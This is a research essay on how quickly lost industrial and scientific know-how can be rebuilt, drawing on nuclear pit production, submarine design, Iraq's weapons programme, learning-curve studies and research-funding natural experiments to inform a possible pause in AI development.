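A pit is the plutonium core of a nuclear weapon. During the Cold War the United States could make more than a thousand pits a year, most recently at the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado. Production there stopped in 1989 after federal agents raided the site over suspected environmental crimes. The country has since restarted production on a small scale, which went fairly well, and is trying to restart it on a large scale.

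In 1996 the Department of Energy chose Los Alamos for limited production of plutonium pits. The laboratory already had a working plutonium building and staff experienced in handling the metal, but it lacked production equipment and approved procedures. In April 2003 it delivered the first pit since 1989 that met the specifications for use in the stockpile. The government had approved a plan with fixed milestones and funding in April 2001, and Jeanne Ball, the project director, wrote in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Nuclear Weapons Journal* (2003) that the team kept to both.

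In June 2002 the team was three months behind in qualifying its process and had failed a quality assurance review. Ball said this was because people had concentrated on making pits and on interesting technical problems, and had put off the tedious paperwork. They caught up partly by making more practice pits than planned. Ball had worried that the extra pits would be a distraction, but the assembly team persuaded her.

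Ball was writing about her own project in her employer's magazine, and the schedule she met was set eleven years after Rocky Flats stopped. The 2003 pit was only the first in a series made to qualify the process, and Los Alamos did not make a pit certified for use in a weapon until 2007. Still, a team that had never run a pit factory went from an approved plan to an acceptable pit in two years, on schedule.

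She ended by warning that "the only way to retain a pit manufacturing capability is to build pits". Los Alamos built them for a few more years and stopped in 2012, when it had made as many as the government then needed. No American site has made more than 11 in a year since 1989, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapon “Pit” Production Options for Congress*.

The large restart has gone much worse. The law requires NNSA to be able to make 80 pits a year by 2030. Its 2018 plan was to make 30 at Los Alamos and 50 at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. By 2021 NNSA's acting head expected to miss the deadline by two to five years, and a separate review of the Savannah River plant suggested a date of 2036. The admiral in charge of US nuclear forces testified in 2022 that no amount of money could recover the lost time. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2023) identified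 at least $18 billion to $24 billion in potential costs and found that NNSA had neither a complete schedule nor a full cost estimate.

Los Alamos finished its first certified pit for a new warhead, the W87-1, in October 2024, twelve years after its last one. But the estimated cost has kept rising. In October 2026 NNSA budgeted $23.5 billion for the main building at Savannah River alone (ExchangeMonitor, *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building*, 2026). In *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, Spaulding and Asplund (2026) accuse NNSA of cutting corners on safety to speed up the work, and argue that the existing pits are not ageing badly enough to justify the hurry.

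Nobody has worked out how much of this delay comes from lost skill, but it is probably a small part. Most of the trouble is in constructing large buildings for handling plutonium under modern safety rules. Fixing Fogbank production, mainly a knowledge problem, cost about a thousandth as much as the Savannah River building. The skill also cannot be very hard to recover, since Los Alamos has now recovered it twice on a small scale. However, a factory that makes 50 pits a year will need many more skilled workers than Los Alamos has ever had to train, and they cannot get much practice until the building exists.

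### Could the United States test again?

On 30 October 2025 President Donald Trump announced he had instructed the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. A few days later his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. According to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026), the United States was still observing its 1992 moratorium on explosive tests in July 2026, so its readiness to resume them can only be estimated.

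In its plan for fiscal year 2018, NNSA estimated that a simple nuclear test would take six to ten months to prepare if the government waived some of the usual rules. It estimated two to three years for a test with a full set of instruments, and about five years for a test to develop a new kind of weapon.

The gap between the first two estimates shows that restart time depends on what counts as a restart. The United States could probably set off an underground explosion within a year, because it knows how to do so and has kept a site in Nevada. Learning something useful from the explosion would take longer, because that requires instruments and people who can interpret them, and many of the specialists who built the instruments for earlier tests have retired. Part of the difference between ten months and three years is due to regulations, which a government in a hurry could waive, but it would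 still need experienced people.

NNSA has never had to meet any of these estimates. It has also studied its facilities more closely than its staffing needs. In 2024 it drew up a twenty-year plan with 46 investments in scientific facilities. It also collected estimates of the staff it would need, but GAO found that it did not fully assess them. Officials said they had concentrated on facilities to meet a deadline for another plan.

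### Submarine designers in Britain and the United States

Britain did most of the design work for its Vanguard missile submarines in the 1980s and did not order the next class, the Astute attack submarines, until 1997. In between, many designers left the shipyard at Barrow-in-Furness, which had a new owner with little experience of submarines. The Ministry of Defence had also cut its technical staff and given the contractor more responsibility for the design.

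By 2009 the project was nearly five years late and more than £1 billion over budget. The yard had adopted three-dimensional design software that its staff did not yet know how to use well for submarines. From 2003, engineers from Electric Boat, which designs submarines for the US Navy, helped with the software and with planning the construction. The first boat entered service in 2010.

Lost skills were clearly part of the problem, since the British paid foreign engineers to supply them. But the contract also set an unrealistic price and schedule, and the software would have been difficult even for an experienced team. The gap in design work therefore accounts for at most the full delay of nearly five years, and may account for much less.

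The remedy depended on another country having kept its designers in practice. If one country paused AI development alone, it could later hire experts from abroad in the same way. After an international halt, no foreign company would have kept its experts in practice the way Electric Boat had.

The US Navy faced a similar gap in the 2000s when, for the first time in decades, it had no new submarine class to design after the current one. It asked the RAND Corporation, a research institute, whether to keep surplus designers or let them go and rebuild the workforce later. In *Sustaining U.S. Nuclear Submarine Design Capabilities* (2007), John Schank and colleagues modelled how many designers the shipyards would need each year, how quickly people would leave, and how long newcomers would take to become fully productive. They compared the total cost of different policies, including the extra cost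 of a late or inefficient design project. They recommended that the Navy either keep more designers than it currently needed, or start the next design early and spread it over more years.

An example with invented numbers shows how such a comparison works. Suppose a shipyard will need 1,000 designers in ten years. Each trained designer can train two newcomers a year, and the newcomers can train others after their first year, so the workforce can triple annually. If the yard keeps 200 designers, it will pass 1,000 in the second year of rebuilding, compared with the fourth year if it keeps only 20. Keeping the additional 180 people for ten years, at $200,000 a year each, would cost $360 million. This is worthwhile if the delay it avoids, about two years, would cost more.

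In this example, going from 20 designers to 200 saves two years, but going from 200 to 600 saves only one more and costs over twice as much. The calculation also assumes that surplus designers stay good at their jobs, which they may not if they have nothing real to design. The RAND team's other option, starting early, has the advantage of giving them real work.

The RAND study is a forecast, so it is weaker evidence than an actual restart. Also, much of its data came from the shipyards, which would have been paid for any surplus staff.

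### Iraq after 1991

Iraq's nuclear weapons programme is the closest case to an imposed halt. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council forbade Iraq to develop nuclear weapons, and inspectors destroyed or removed much of what the bombing had left. Saddam Hussein ended the programme that year but hoped to revive it eventually. After the 2003 invasion, an American-led team under Charles Duelfer searched the country and questioned its scientists. The team published its findings, usually called the Duelfer Report, in 2004.

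Iraq had tried to save both its tacit and its explicit knowledge. From about 1992 the government moved many nuclear scientists into related jobs in its military industries to keep the core of the programme together. The investigators thought this work had helped the scientists maintain their knowledge. Some people also kept documents and equipment they should have surrendered; one scientist buried centrifuge plans and parts in his garden. Yet the investigators concluded that Iraq's ability to rebuild the programme had decayed steadily after 1991, and they found no evidence of a concerted effort to restart it.

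This conclusion deserves some weight because the United States had gone to war partly over claims that Iraq was rebuilding its weapons programmes, so American investigators had little reason to understate what was left. It also suggests that related work is only a partial substitute for work on the programme itself. An engineer who designs conventional weapons keeps many general skills, but neither he nor his old team gets any practice at enriching uranium.

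But Iraq's case combines the effects of the halt with those of other conditions. Twelve years of sanctions impoverished the country and cut its scientists off from foreign colleagues and suppliers, and the programme's facilities were gone. Iraq had also never finished a bomb, so its scientists had less complete knowledge to preserve than the Americans had. Because Iraq never tried to restart the programme, nobody knows how long that would have taken. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument about uninvention predicts some loss of knowledge under these conditions, but almost any other theory would too.

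### Comparing the cases

| Programme | Gap | What survived | What was missing | Delay and cost | How the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fogbank | About 16 years | Pilot plant, a few records | Main plant, nearly all experienced staff, knowledge of the impurity | 1 year late; $69 million extra | Two years of trial production and investigation |
| Pits, small scale | 14 years | Plutonium building and staff | Production equipment, approved procedures | On schedule under the 2001 plan | Practice pits and operator training |
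| Pits, 80 a year | Since 1989 | Small-scale production | Large factory and its workforce | At least 2 to 6 years late; $18 billion to $24 billion or more | Still open |
| Nuclear tests | Since 1992 | Test site, laboratories, small experiments | Many people with test experience | Estimates run from 6 months to 5 years | No restart yet |
| Astute submarine | About a decade between designs | Shipyard, some designers | Experienced designers, government experts | Nearly 5 years late; over £1 billion extra | Help from American engineers |
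| Iraq's nuclear programme | 12 years | Scientists in related jobs, hidden documents | Facilities, suppliers, practice | Unknown | No restart |

Fogbank and the first new pit are the two completed restarts where the time is easiest to measure. In both, staff needed about two years to learn to make an acceptable product, a short time compared with the gaps of 14 and 16 years. These cases don't suggest that restart time grows in proportion to the gap, but two cases are far too few to establish a rule, and both teams had a pilot plant or a laboratory to practise in. The longest delays came from construction and from projects with several problems at once.

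The cases are also not a fair sample of restarts, because auditors and journalists investigate programmes that go wrong. GAO examined Fogbank while reviewing whether NNSA was managing its refurbishments properly. A restart that goes well may produce only a press release. In November 2026 NNSA approved Y-12 to resume production of a special alloy for warheads after twenty years, according to the Department of Energy's *U.S. Restores Key Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing Capability After 20 Years* (2026). Experts from Los Alamos and Livermore had checked the process and the product. The announcement gives no cost and mentions no serious trouble, though an agency would be unlikely to advertise any.

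Y-12 could take its time over the alloy because it had a stock of old material to use in the meantime. Old material also helped NNSA with the B61 bomb. NNSA failed to make a substitute for an essential plastic it no longer produced, so it salvaged the original from bombs it was taking apart. Saved model weights would give AI companies a similar reserve, since they could keep selling the old model while new staff learned to train another.

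Some of the missing cases would make restarts look harder. A government that expects a restart to be too difficult may never attempt one, and may instead buy the product abroad or redesign the weapon so that the product isn't needed. Lists of failed restarts rarely include these decisions because no restart was attempted.

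## How fast factories forget: statistical studies

Restarts are rare, and lost skill is only one of the problems in each. Economists have tried to measure it separately by studying factories that made the same product hundreds of times, at a pace that rose and fell. If a factory needs more hours per unit after a slow period, and nothing else has changed, it has probably lost some know-how. Economists use the term "organisational forgetting" for the loss of productive know-how when an organisation stops or slows an activity. Their estimates range from no loss to a quarter of the know-how every month.

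### The learning curve, with and without forgetting

In 1936 T. P. Wright observed that aircraft makers needed less labour per plane the more planes they had built. Engineers came to expect a fall of about 20 percent with each doubling of the total. If the hundredth plane takes 100,000 hours, the two-hundredth takes 80,000 and the four-hundredth 64,000. The formula for this learning curve is:

unit cost = A · K^(−b)

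K is the factory's stock of experience, which in the simplest version is the number of units it has built. A is the cost of the first unit, and b sets how steeply costs fall as experience grows. If costs fall 20 percent each time K doubles, b is about 0.32, because 2^(−0.32) is about 0.80.

In this version a plane built twenty years ago adds as much to the factory's skill as one built last month. To allow for forgetting, economists let the stock of experience shrink a little every month:

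K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t−1)

Here K(t) is the stock of experience in month t, K(t−1) is the stock a month earlier, and q(t−1) is the number of units the factory built in that earlier month. Lambda (λ) is the share of experience that the factory keeps from one month to the next. If λ is 1, the factory loses no experience, and if λ is 0.96, it loses 4 percent a month.

Suppose a factory makes ten units a month and λ is 0.96. Its experience levels off at 250 units, where the monthly loss of 4 percent equals the ten new units. If production then stops, half the experience is gone after about 17 months, and 23 percent remains after three years. With b at 0.32, the first unit made after a three-year stop costs 0.23^(−0.32), or about 1.6 times as much as the last one before it. If the factory then goes back to ten units a month, the extra cost falls from 60 percent to about 23 percent after one year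 and 12 percent after two.

### The first estimates

Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple introduced this formula in a 1990 study of Liberty ships, the cargo ships that American yards mass-produced during the Second World War. The ships suited the study because many yards built the same design, started at different times and changed their pace. The physicist César Hidalgo puts the estimated loss at 15 to 25 percent a month in his 2025 book *The Infinite Alphabet*, as quoted by the blogger kingcnut in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*. At 25 percent, about 3 percent of a yard's experience would remain after a year without production. Worker turnover, the most obvious explanation, did not account for the loss.

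In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard (2000) applied the formula to the L-1011, an airliner that Lockheed made between 1970 and 1984. Lockheed gave him the labour hours for 238 of the 250 planes. Because demand was volatile, output varied between 4 and 42 planes a year, which makes it much easier to separate forgetting from slow learning. When production is steady, a factory that learns fast and forgets a little looks much the same as one that learns more slowly and forgets nothing.

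The early L-1011s followed an ordinary learning curve. The 112th plane, in the fifth year, took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. Production then slowed during a slump in air travel, and the hours per plane rose. They were still high in 1980, when Lockheed was building many planes again. An ordinary learning curve cannot turn upwards. Benkard's version included forgetting, which allows hours to rise, and it fitted both halves of the data closely. He estimated that Lockheed kept 96 percent of its experience from one month to the next (λ = 0.96), or about 61 percent over a year.

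That is a fast loss for skilled workers, and Benkard thinks turnover accounts for part of it. Lockheed's union contract let senior workers who faced layoffs take the jobs of junior ones, who could then displace others. A single opening could move up to ten people into unfamiliar work.

He also measured how much experience carried over to a new version of the plane. From 1978 Lockheed built a shorter model, the L-1011-500, on the same production line. Only about 70 percent of the experience transferred, so the first L-1011-500 needed roughly 25 percent more labour than another plane of the old type would have.

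### Other reasons for rising costs

Any disruption that slows work can look like forgetting if the economist has no data on it. Both early estimates drew this objection.

Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used better records of the wartime yards from the National Archives to account for changes in the mix of ships and to examine labour turnover directly. A yard that switches to an unfamiliar type of ship needs more hours per ship, and if a model leaves out the switch, those extra hours appear as forgetting. Thompson's estimated rates of forgetting were much lower than the earlier ones and, in his words, "may well be zero". In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001), he had already found that estimates of the yards' learning changed once he included their investment in equipment, and that some of the gain in productivity had come from lower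 quality. If experience explains less of the improvement than economists had thought, estimates of how fast it faded are also less reliable.

Hidalgo is more definite about these results than Thompson is. In the passage that kingcnut quotes, he gives Thompson's rate as 3 to 6 percent a month and infers that an idle shipyard would lose half its knowledge in about a year. That is correct at 6 percent, but at 3 percent the loss would take almost two years.

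Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*, argue that economists have overstated forgetting in aircraft production as well. Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski had analysed the costs of the MD-80 airliner as economists at McDonnell Douglas in the 1980s, so they knew what else goes wrong when a factory speeds up. Parts run short, for example, and airlines with grounded planes may demand spares that the factory has to take from unfinished planes. Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, reports that the team included these disruptions, along with strikes, in a model of MD-80 costs. The model closely matched the rise in costs without including any forgetting. The team had no data on parts shortages for the L-1011, so they used a substitute measure and estimated a much smaller role for forgetting than Benkard had.

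Their other evidence comes from strikes, when the usual workers stop and managers keep the production line going. Costs at both companies rose slightly around a strike and soon returned to normal. Strikes are a weak test of forgetting. The Lockheed strike of 1977 lasted three months, and by Benkard's figures, three months without any production would remove only about 12 percent of the company's experience and raise labour hours by about 8 percent. The same workers also return after a strike, which they often don't after layoffs.

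The argument about parts is stronger. Benkard tested whether the strike could explain the rise in hours and found it could not, but he had very little data on materials. Lockheed probably did forget, at less than 4 percent a month, but the available data can't show how much less.

Studies of other products have not settled the question. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2021), in the online appendix to *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, tried the formula on wartime labour records for many kinds of ships, aircraft and vehicles. The best fit was a λ of 0.91, which would leave 32 percent of experience after a year. But the fit hardly changed when they varied λ from 0.8 to 1, so the records are almost as consistent with no forgetting as with a loss of 20 percent a month. This may be because wartime factories stayed busy, which gave workers little chance to forget.

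Agrawal and Muthulingam (2015), in *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?*, studied quality instead of cost, in 2,732 improvement projects at 295 suppliers of a car manufacturer. Forgetting affected 16 percent of the quality gains that suppliers had made through their own practice. By contrast, Egelman, Epple and colleagues (2013), in *Learning by Doing in a Multi-Product Manufacturing Environment*, found no evidence of forgetting in ten years of weekly data from a factory that made high-technology hardware. Argote and Epple, who had first reported forgetting in shipyards, both worked on this study. The factory also transferred its know-how quickly from each generation of its main product to the next. Egelman and colleagues list six earlier studies that found significant forgetting and two that found little or none. That count may somewhat overstate how common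 forgetting is, since a study that finds an effect is usually easier to publish.

### People who leave and people who stay

An organisation can forget because experienced people leave or because those who stay get out of practice. Factory records rarely show which, because many workers contribute to each unit. David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, avoided this problem by studying ambulance companies in Mississippi, where records identify the paramedic on each call. They analysed about 140,000 calls to injured patients between 2001 and 2005, and used records going back to 1991 to calculate each paramedic's experience. They measured performance by the time from the alert to the patient's arrival at hospital. The comparison is fairer than most because dispatchers send whichever ambulance is close and free, so experienced paramedics are not given easier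 cases.

The companies kept about 70 percent of their experience from one quarter to the next, which leaves about 25 percent after a year. David and Brachet then separated the experience of current paramedics from that of former ones. Each quarter, companies kept 77 percent of what current paramedics had learned but only 37 percent of what former ones had. If those rates held for a year, 35 percent of a current paramedic's experience would still count, compared with 2 percent of a former paramedic's. Turnover caused about 62 percent of the forgetting, and fading skill caused about 38 percent. On these figures, an organisation that wants to preserve its skills through a quiet period should worry first about keeping its staff, though it will lose some skill even if nobody leaves.

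This forgetting did little harm, however. A paramedic with 50 percent more experience was only about 40 seconds faster, on a job that took 36 minutes on average. By the same estimates, a paramedic who lost three quarters of his experience would take about 5 percent longer, or less than two minutes. At Lockheed, where experience made far more difference, an equal loss would have more than doubled the labour needed for a plane. Judging the harm from forgetting therefore requires estimates of both how fast experience is lost and how much it improves performance.

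Related work did not clearly help to preserve the skill. Paramedics who had handled many medical emergencies, such as strokes and heart attacks, were not reliably faster with injured patients. Each extra day between injury calls slowed paramedics by about a second.

Bailey (1989), in *Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, studied a complete break in work, though only in a laboratory. The study paid 35 volunteers, 31 of whom produced usable data, to spend four to eight hours learning to assemble and disassemble a mechanical device, then to return up to 114 days later and do it again. How much they forgot depended on how much they had learned and how long they had been away, but not on how quickly they had learned it. Bailey also distinguishes procedural tasks, such as operating a computer, from continuous-control tasks, such as riding a bicycle. People may forget much of how to do the first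 kind but almost nothing of the second.

Procedures fade faster than skills like riding a bicycle, the standard example of tacit knowledge, but they are also about the easiest kind of knowledge to write down. A good manual may therefore restore the skills that people who stay in the field lose fastest, which is mildly encouraging for anyone planning a pause. A manual does much less to replace a person who has left.

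### How much the disputed rate matters

The table applies each estimate to a factory that stops completely for three years. It uses the same learning curve throughout (b = 0.32), so only the rate of forgetting varies.

| Loss per month | Source of the estimate | Experience left after one year | Experience left after three years | Cost of the next unit after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Argote, Beckman and Epple, upper figure | 3% | 0.003% | 27 times as high |
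| 15% | Argote, Beckman and Epple, lower figure | 14% | 0.3% | 6.5 times |
| 11% | David and Brachet | 24% | 1.4% | 4 times |
| 9% | Lafond and colleagues | 32% | 3% | 3 times |
| 6% | Thompson, upper figure in Hidalgo's book | 48% | 11% | 2 times |
| 4% | Benkard | 61% | 23% | 1.6 times |
| 3% | Thompson, lower figure in Hidalgo's book | 69% | 33% | 1.4 times |
| 0% | Egelman and colleagues | 100% | 100% | No change |

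The top row shows a cost 27 times as high, which can't be right. At a loss of 25 percent a month, a factory that makes ten units a month never accumulates more than 40 units of experience, and its first unit cost only about three times as much as its latest. A cost 27 times as high would mean that the staff had become far worse at the job than beginners. The formula gives this result because it assumes that experience keeps shrinking at the same rate forever. In reality the loss must slow at some point, if only because drawings and machines survive.

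The steepness of the learning curve also matters. Benkard estimated b at 0.63, about twice the usual value, because a company that forgets while it produces must also be learning faster to reach the same result. With his value for b, a loss of 4 percent a month makes the next unit 2.5 times as expensive after three years, instead of 1.6 times. The table takes the rate of forgetting from one study and the learning curve from another, which is risky.

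For manufacturing, the evidence better supports the estimates in the lower half of the table. Thompson had better data on the Liberty ships than the researchers he corrected, and Kleiner and his co-authors gave plausible reasons to reduce Benkard's figure too. A loss of a few percent a month would matter over three years, but a factory could recover from it.

### From factories to AI research

Running large training jobs is probably the AI work most like an aircraft production line. The same engineers manage one run after another and presumably get better at it. But no study has estimated λ or b for this work.

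AI developers would probably forget more slowly than Lockheed did. Benkard points out that workers in labour-intensive industries, such as aircraft and ships, learn by repeating their own tasks, whereas engineers in capital-intensive ones, such as semiconductors, learn mostly by making small adjustments to the process. AI training is more like semiconductor manufacturing, and its engineers record many of their adjustments in code. The hardware factory where Egelman and colleagues found no forgetting may therefore be a better guide than a wartime shipyard, although that factory never closed.

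Learning curves are harder to apply to research than to shipbuilding. A shipyard can build the same ship repeatedly and improve by using fewer hours, but researchers have to find something new each time, so research has no unit cost that economists could follow from month to month. A team might remember all its old methods and still lose its sense of which new ideas are worth trying, and a learning curve would not show that loss.

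Know-how in AI also goes out of date. Lockheed kept its production process almost unchanged, so the skills its workers lost would still have been useful. Much of what an AI engineer knows about this year's chips may be worthless in five years whether or not there is a pause. The formula counts experience as lost when it stops helping, whatever the reason. An estimate of λ for AI in normal times would therefore include this obsolescence and exaggerate the damage done by a pause. A research ban might keep some know-how relevant for longer, because methods would stop changing.

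The kind of pause determines what happens to q, the flow of new experience. Under a training halt, engineers would still learn from smaller runs part of what they learn from large ones. If that part were a fixed share, as with the two versions of the L-1011, their experience would fall to that share of its old level and stay there. Under a research ban, q would drop to zero for the banned work. None of the industrial studies covers anything so severe, since Lockheed built four planes even in its slowest year.

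## What happens when scientists lose their posts or funding: natural experiments

Economists have counted the papers scientists published before and after losing a job, a grant or a leading colleague, because research has no unit cost like a factory's. Tax and census records also show where some of the people went.

Simple counts can mislead, because the best scientists gather in the best departments and weak projects are the most likely to lose funding. When an outside shock, such as a racist law or a late government budget, affects some scientists but not others who were doing equally well, the shock probably caused any later difference between the two groups.

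### Why some departments never caught up

In 1933, two months after taking power, the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists and political opponents from German universities, and later from Austrian ones. About 15 percent of scientists lost their posts, including Albert Einstein, Max Born and Erwin Schrödinger. Some departments lost many people and others none. During the Second World War, Allied bombs destroyed the buildings of some universities and missed others completely. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) compared the two shocks to find out whether people or facilities mattered more.

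Waldinger (2012) reports in *Invest in brains, not buildings, to raise scientific output and impact* that losing 10 percent of its scientists cut a department's output by about 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, while losing 10 percent of its buildings cut it by only 0.05. If departments' output follows a bell curve, these losses would take a department in the exact middle down to about the 42nd and 48th percentiles, respectively. Departments that lost buildings to bombing had recovered by 1961, but those that lost scientists were still behind almost fifty years after the losses.

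Fifty years is longer than a career, so the loss of the dismissed scientists' own work cannot explain the whole gap. Waldinger attributes it to recruitment, because leading scientists attract other good ones. Once the stars are gone, he told Clarivate, "the quality of hires collapses and does not recover". Departments that lost their stars suffered much more than those that lost ordinary staff.

If that is right, other departments gained part of what the weakened ones lost, because talented physicists who avoided a weakened department presumably worked elsewhere. The fifty-year gap is therefore a poor guide to how a worldwide AI pause would affect the field, since every laboratory would restart at once. It is more relevant to a company or country that pauses alone. Its best people could join competitors, and it might then struggle to recruit for a long time.

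Waldinger also cautions that science now relies much more on expensive equipment, such as particle accelerators. AI is an extreme case, because a frontier laboratory that lost most of its chips could not train a large model however good its staff were. We therefore can't assume people matter four times as much as equipment in AI.

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang studied another natural experiment, the deaths of leading scientists. After a star died, the quality-adjusted output of collaborators fell by 5 to 8 percent and stayed lower. The loss fell mainly on people who worked on similar ideas, and less on those who were only physically or socially close to the star. According to MIT News, the decline appeared only several years after the death, and collaborations already under way were not affected. This suggests that losing the star's ideas hurt collaborators more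 than losing the star's labour. If so, an AI company could lose its most valuable people and notice little effect until it had finished the projects they left behind.

The same deaths also opened fields to newcomers. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2015), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They used an algorithm that groups papers by topic to identify each star's subfields, then matched these with similar subfields whose stars had lived. After a death, the star's former collaborators published about 21 percent fewer papers in the subfield, while everyone else published about 9 percent more. Because collaborators had written only about a ninth of the papers before the death, the increase from everyone else offset the whole decline within five years.

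The additional papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Many came from scientists new to the subfield, who worked on its central topics but mostly did not build on the star's papers. Rivals seem to have stayed out mainly because stars were so hard to challenge. Outsiders entered less often where the star's collaborators formed a tight group or controlled grants and journals.

This is evidence against the idea that a field declines when its best people go. Able outsiders made important contributions without having worked with the leading figure. But they came from neighbouring fields where they had jobs, grants and recent practice, and they joined subfields that still had many experienced people. A research ban would deny AI newcomers most of these advantages. Azoulay and his co-authors also warn against applying their results to sciences that depend on a few very large teams,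 such as particle physics, and training a frontier model is closer to that kind of work than to running a small biology laboratory. The results fit AI theory and small-scale experiments better, and a pause that broke the influence of today's leading researchers might even do some good there.

### Who leaves when the money stops

Unlike a dismissal or a death, a pause in AI development may end. The closest large study of a temporary stop is about the R01, the main grant that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gives to biomedical laboratories. An R01 usually lasts four or five years, and the head of the laboratory can then apply to renew it. Even successful applicants may have to wait for the money, for instance because Congress passed the federal budget late.

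Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, looked only at grants that the NIH eventually renewed. About a fifth had lapsed for more than 30 days, and half of those gaps lasted less than three months. The team linked university payroll data to tax records and compared people in laboratories whose funding was interrupted with people in laboratories whose funding arrived on time.

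In laboratories with a single R01, a funding gap raised the chance that a member would not be working in the United States by 3 percentage points. Tham and colleagues describe this as an increase of about 40 percent because they compare it with the rise in laboratories without a gap. In those laboratories, the share not working in the country rose by 8 points, from about 4 percent just before the renewal date to about 12 percent five years after it. The effect of the gap appeared immediately and lasted at least five years, although funding resumed within months.

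The team then checked who was still in the country at the 2020 census and who was still publishing. The table shows the changes a gap caused, in percentage points.

| People in laboratories with one R01 | Not working in the US | Not working in the US and absent from the census | Not working in the US and not publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +3.0 | +1.6 | +2.6 |
| Graduate students and postdocs | +6.1 | +4.3 | +5.9 |
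| Faculty | +0.3 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Other staff and undergraduates | +2.6 | +1.1 | +2.0 |
| Born in the US | +3.5 | +1.1 | +2.5 |
| Born abroad | +1.8 | +2.8 | +2.5 |

About half of the people whom a gap pushed out of American jobs seem to have left the country for good. Trainees fared worst, and about 70 percent of those who stopped working in the US had gone abroad. Faculty, who usually have long-term contracts, hardly moved. People born abroad were less likely than Americans to stop working, perhaps because their visas depended on a job, but nearly all of those who did stop left the country. (The estimates for smaller groups are imprecise, which is why the figure for absence from the census exceeds the total among people born abroad.)

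The publishing figures probably overstate how many people gave up science. Many trainees and technicians publish nothing in an ordinary year, and researchers at foreign companies may not publish either. But those who left did not usually get better jobs. Among people who kept working in the US, those from interrupted laboratories earned about 20 percent less than the others over the next five years, changed universities more often, and were no more likely to move into industry.

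In the study, funding gaps of more than 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones. Nobody knows at the start how long a gap will last, so people probably begin looking for other work as soon as the money becomes uncertain. One laboratory head said that a technician had already taken another job by the time the funds arrived. Gaps had no measurable effect on employment in laboratories with more than one R01, where the head could move salaries to another grant. People apparently left more because their pay was threatened than because their research was interrupted. OpenAI's brief pauses in 2026 did not threaten researchers' pay.

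The comparison between the laboratories looks fair. Both groups were on similar paths before the renewal date, though the interrupted laboratories had published slightly more, and the results barely changed when the team allowed for how many times each laboratory had resubmitted its application. The effect is modest, since only about three more people in every hundred left American employment. However, each gap hit one laboratory while others nearby were still hiring, and one laboratory head said that "people who are good get picked up by other labs".

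The American research cuts of 2025 and 2026 are a broader shock. The Insider's *The anti-scientific revolution*, which is highly critical of the Trump administration, describes how officials revoked grants over forbidden keywords, dismissed scientists from government advisory posts, and left major programmes in health, climate, biology and physics close to closure. A larger share of people will probably leave than in Tham's study, because revoked grants may never be restored and laboratories that lose money at the same time cannot easily hire one another's staff. It is too early to say how many will leave permanently, since that takes years of employment records to establish.

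The collapse of the Soviet Union gives an idea of how bad a general loss of funding can be. In 1988 the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe had about 27 percent of the world's scientists and engineers. After 1991 the state almost stopped paying for research, and some scientists earned $7 a month or nothing. Russian government estimates, quoted in an early draft of *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2011), put the fall in the number of researchers by 1993 at 35 percent in higher education and 31 percent in industrial research, but only 6.5 percent in the Academy of Sciences, which held the most prestigious posts. Dezhina and Graham (2002) note that many leading scientists took top positions abroad, while thousands of others left science altogether.

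The most alarming figure in this literature, a loss of a third of the staff in two years, comes from a country whose whole economy was failing and where many scientists had to find other work to live. During a pause, most AI researchers would have savings and other job offers, so they would have less need to leave quickly but more opportunity to do so.

### What kept people in research

The financier George Soros set up a foundation to save Soviet science, and in 1993 it began handing out emergency grants of $500, about a year's salary. To save time, it gave one to every eligible applicant who had published at least three papers in leading journals since 1988. This rule made the programme easy to study because it separated scientists with similar careers. For example, a physicist who had published two papers in 1992 and one in 1988 would qualify, while a similar physicist whose earliest paper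 came out in 1987 would not.

In the published version of *Saving Soviet Science*, Ganguli (2017) compared scientists on either side of this line and found that the grants more than doubled the output of those close to it and kept some of them in research. According to her earlier draft, recipients near the line would each have published about 1.7 papers in the four years after the programme without a grant, and the grant added about 1.9 more. In the same draft, about half of the scientists just below the line were still publishing between 1998 and 2002, and a grant raised that share by 40 percentage points.

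The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. Many eligible scientists never applied, and crossing the line raised the chance of receiving a grant by only about 15 percentage points. Ganguli therefore multiplied a small difference in output by more than six to estimate the effect on grant recipients. Her comparison of everyone just above the line with everyone just below, whether or not they applied, showed a 20 percent increase in papers per year, which is still large for a $500 grant.

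The effect of the grants depended on what other options scientists had. Outside Moscow, the grants kept many scientists in research. In Moscow, where other jobs and research funding were easier to find, Ganguli detected no effect on whether scientists stayed in science, but the grants made those who did stay less likely to emigrate.

The foundation also gave about 2,000 of the best scientists an extra $1,000 to share with their teams. These leaders published about 8 percent more than similar scientists who didn't get the money. Their junior co-authors, who were probably team members, were about 12 percentage points more likely to be publishing in the first few years, but this difference later disappeared. By then more of the leaders had emigrated, perhaps because the money had kept them productive enough to get foreign posts. A one-off payment can therefore hold a team together for a while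 without keeping its leader in the country. The sample of likely team members was small, at 456.

American stem-cell researchers faced a milder problem and solved much of it themselves. In August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still work on new lines with other funding. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) measured the effect by tracking papers that cited 16 founding articles in the field. It compared American and foreign output with output in RNA interference, a method for switching off genes that also emerged in 1998 and that the policy did not affect.

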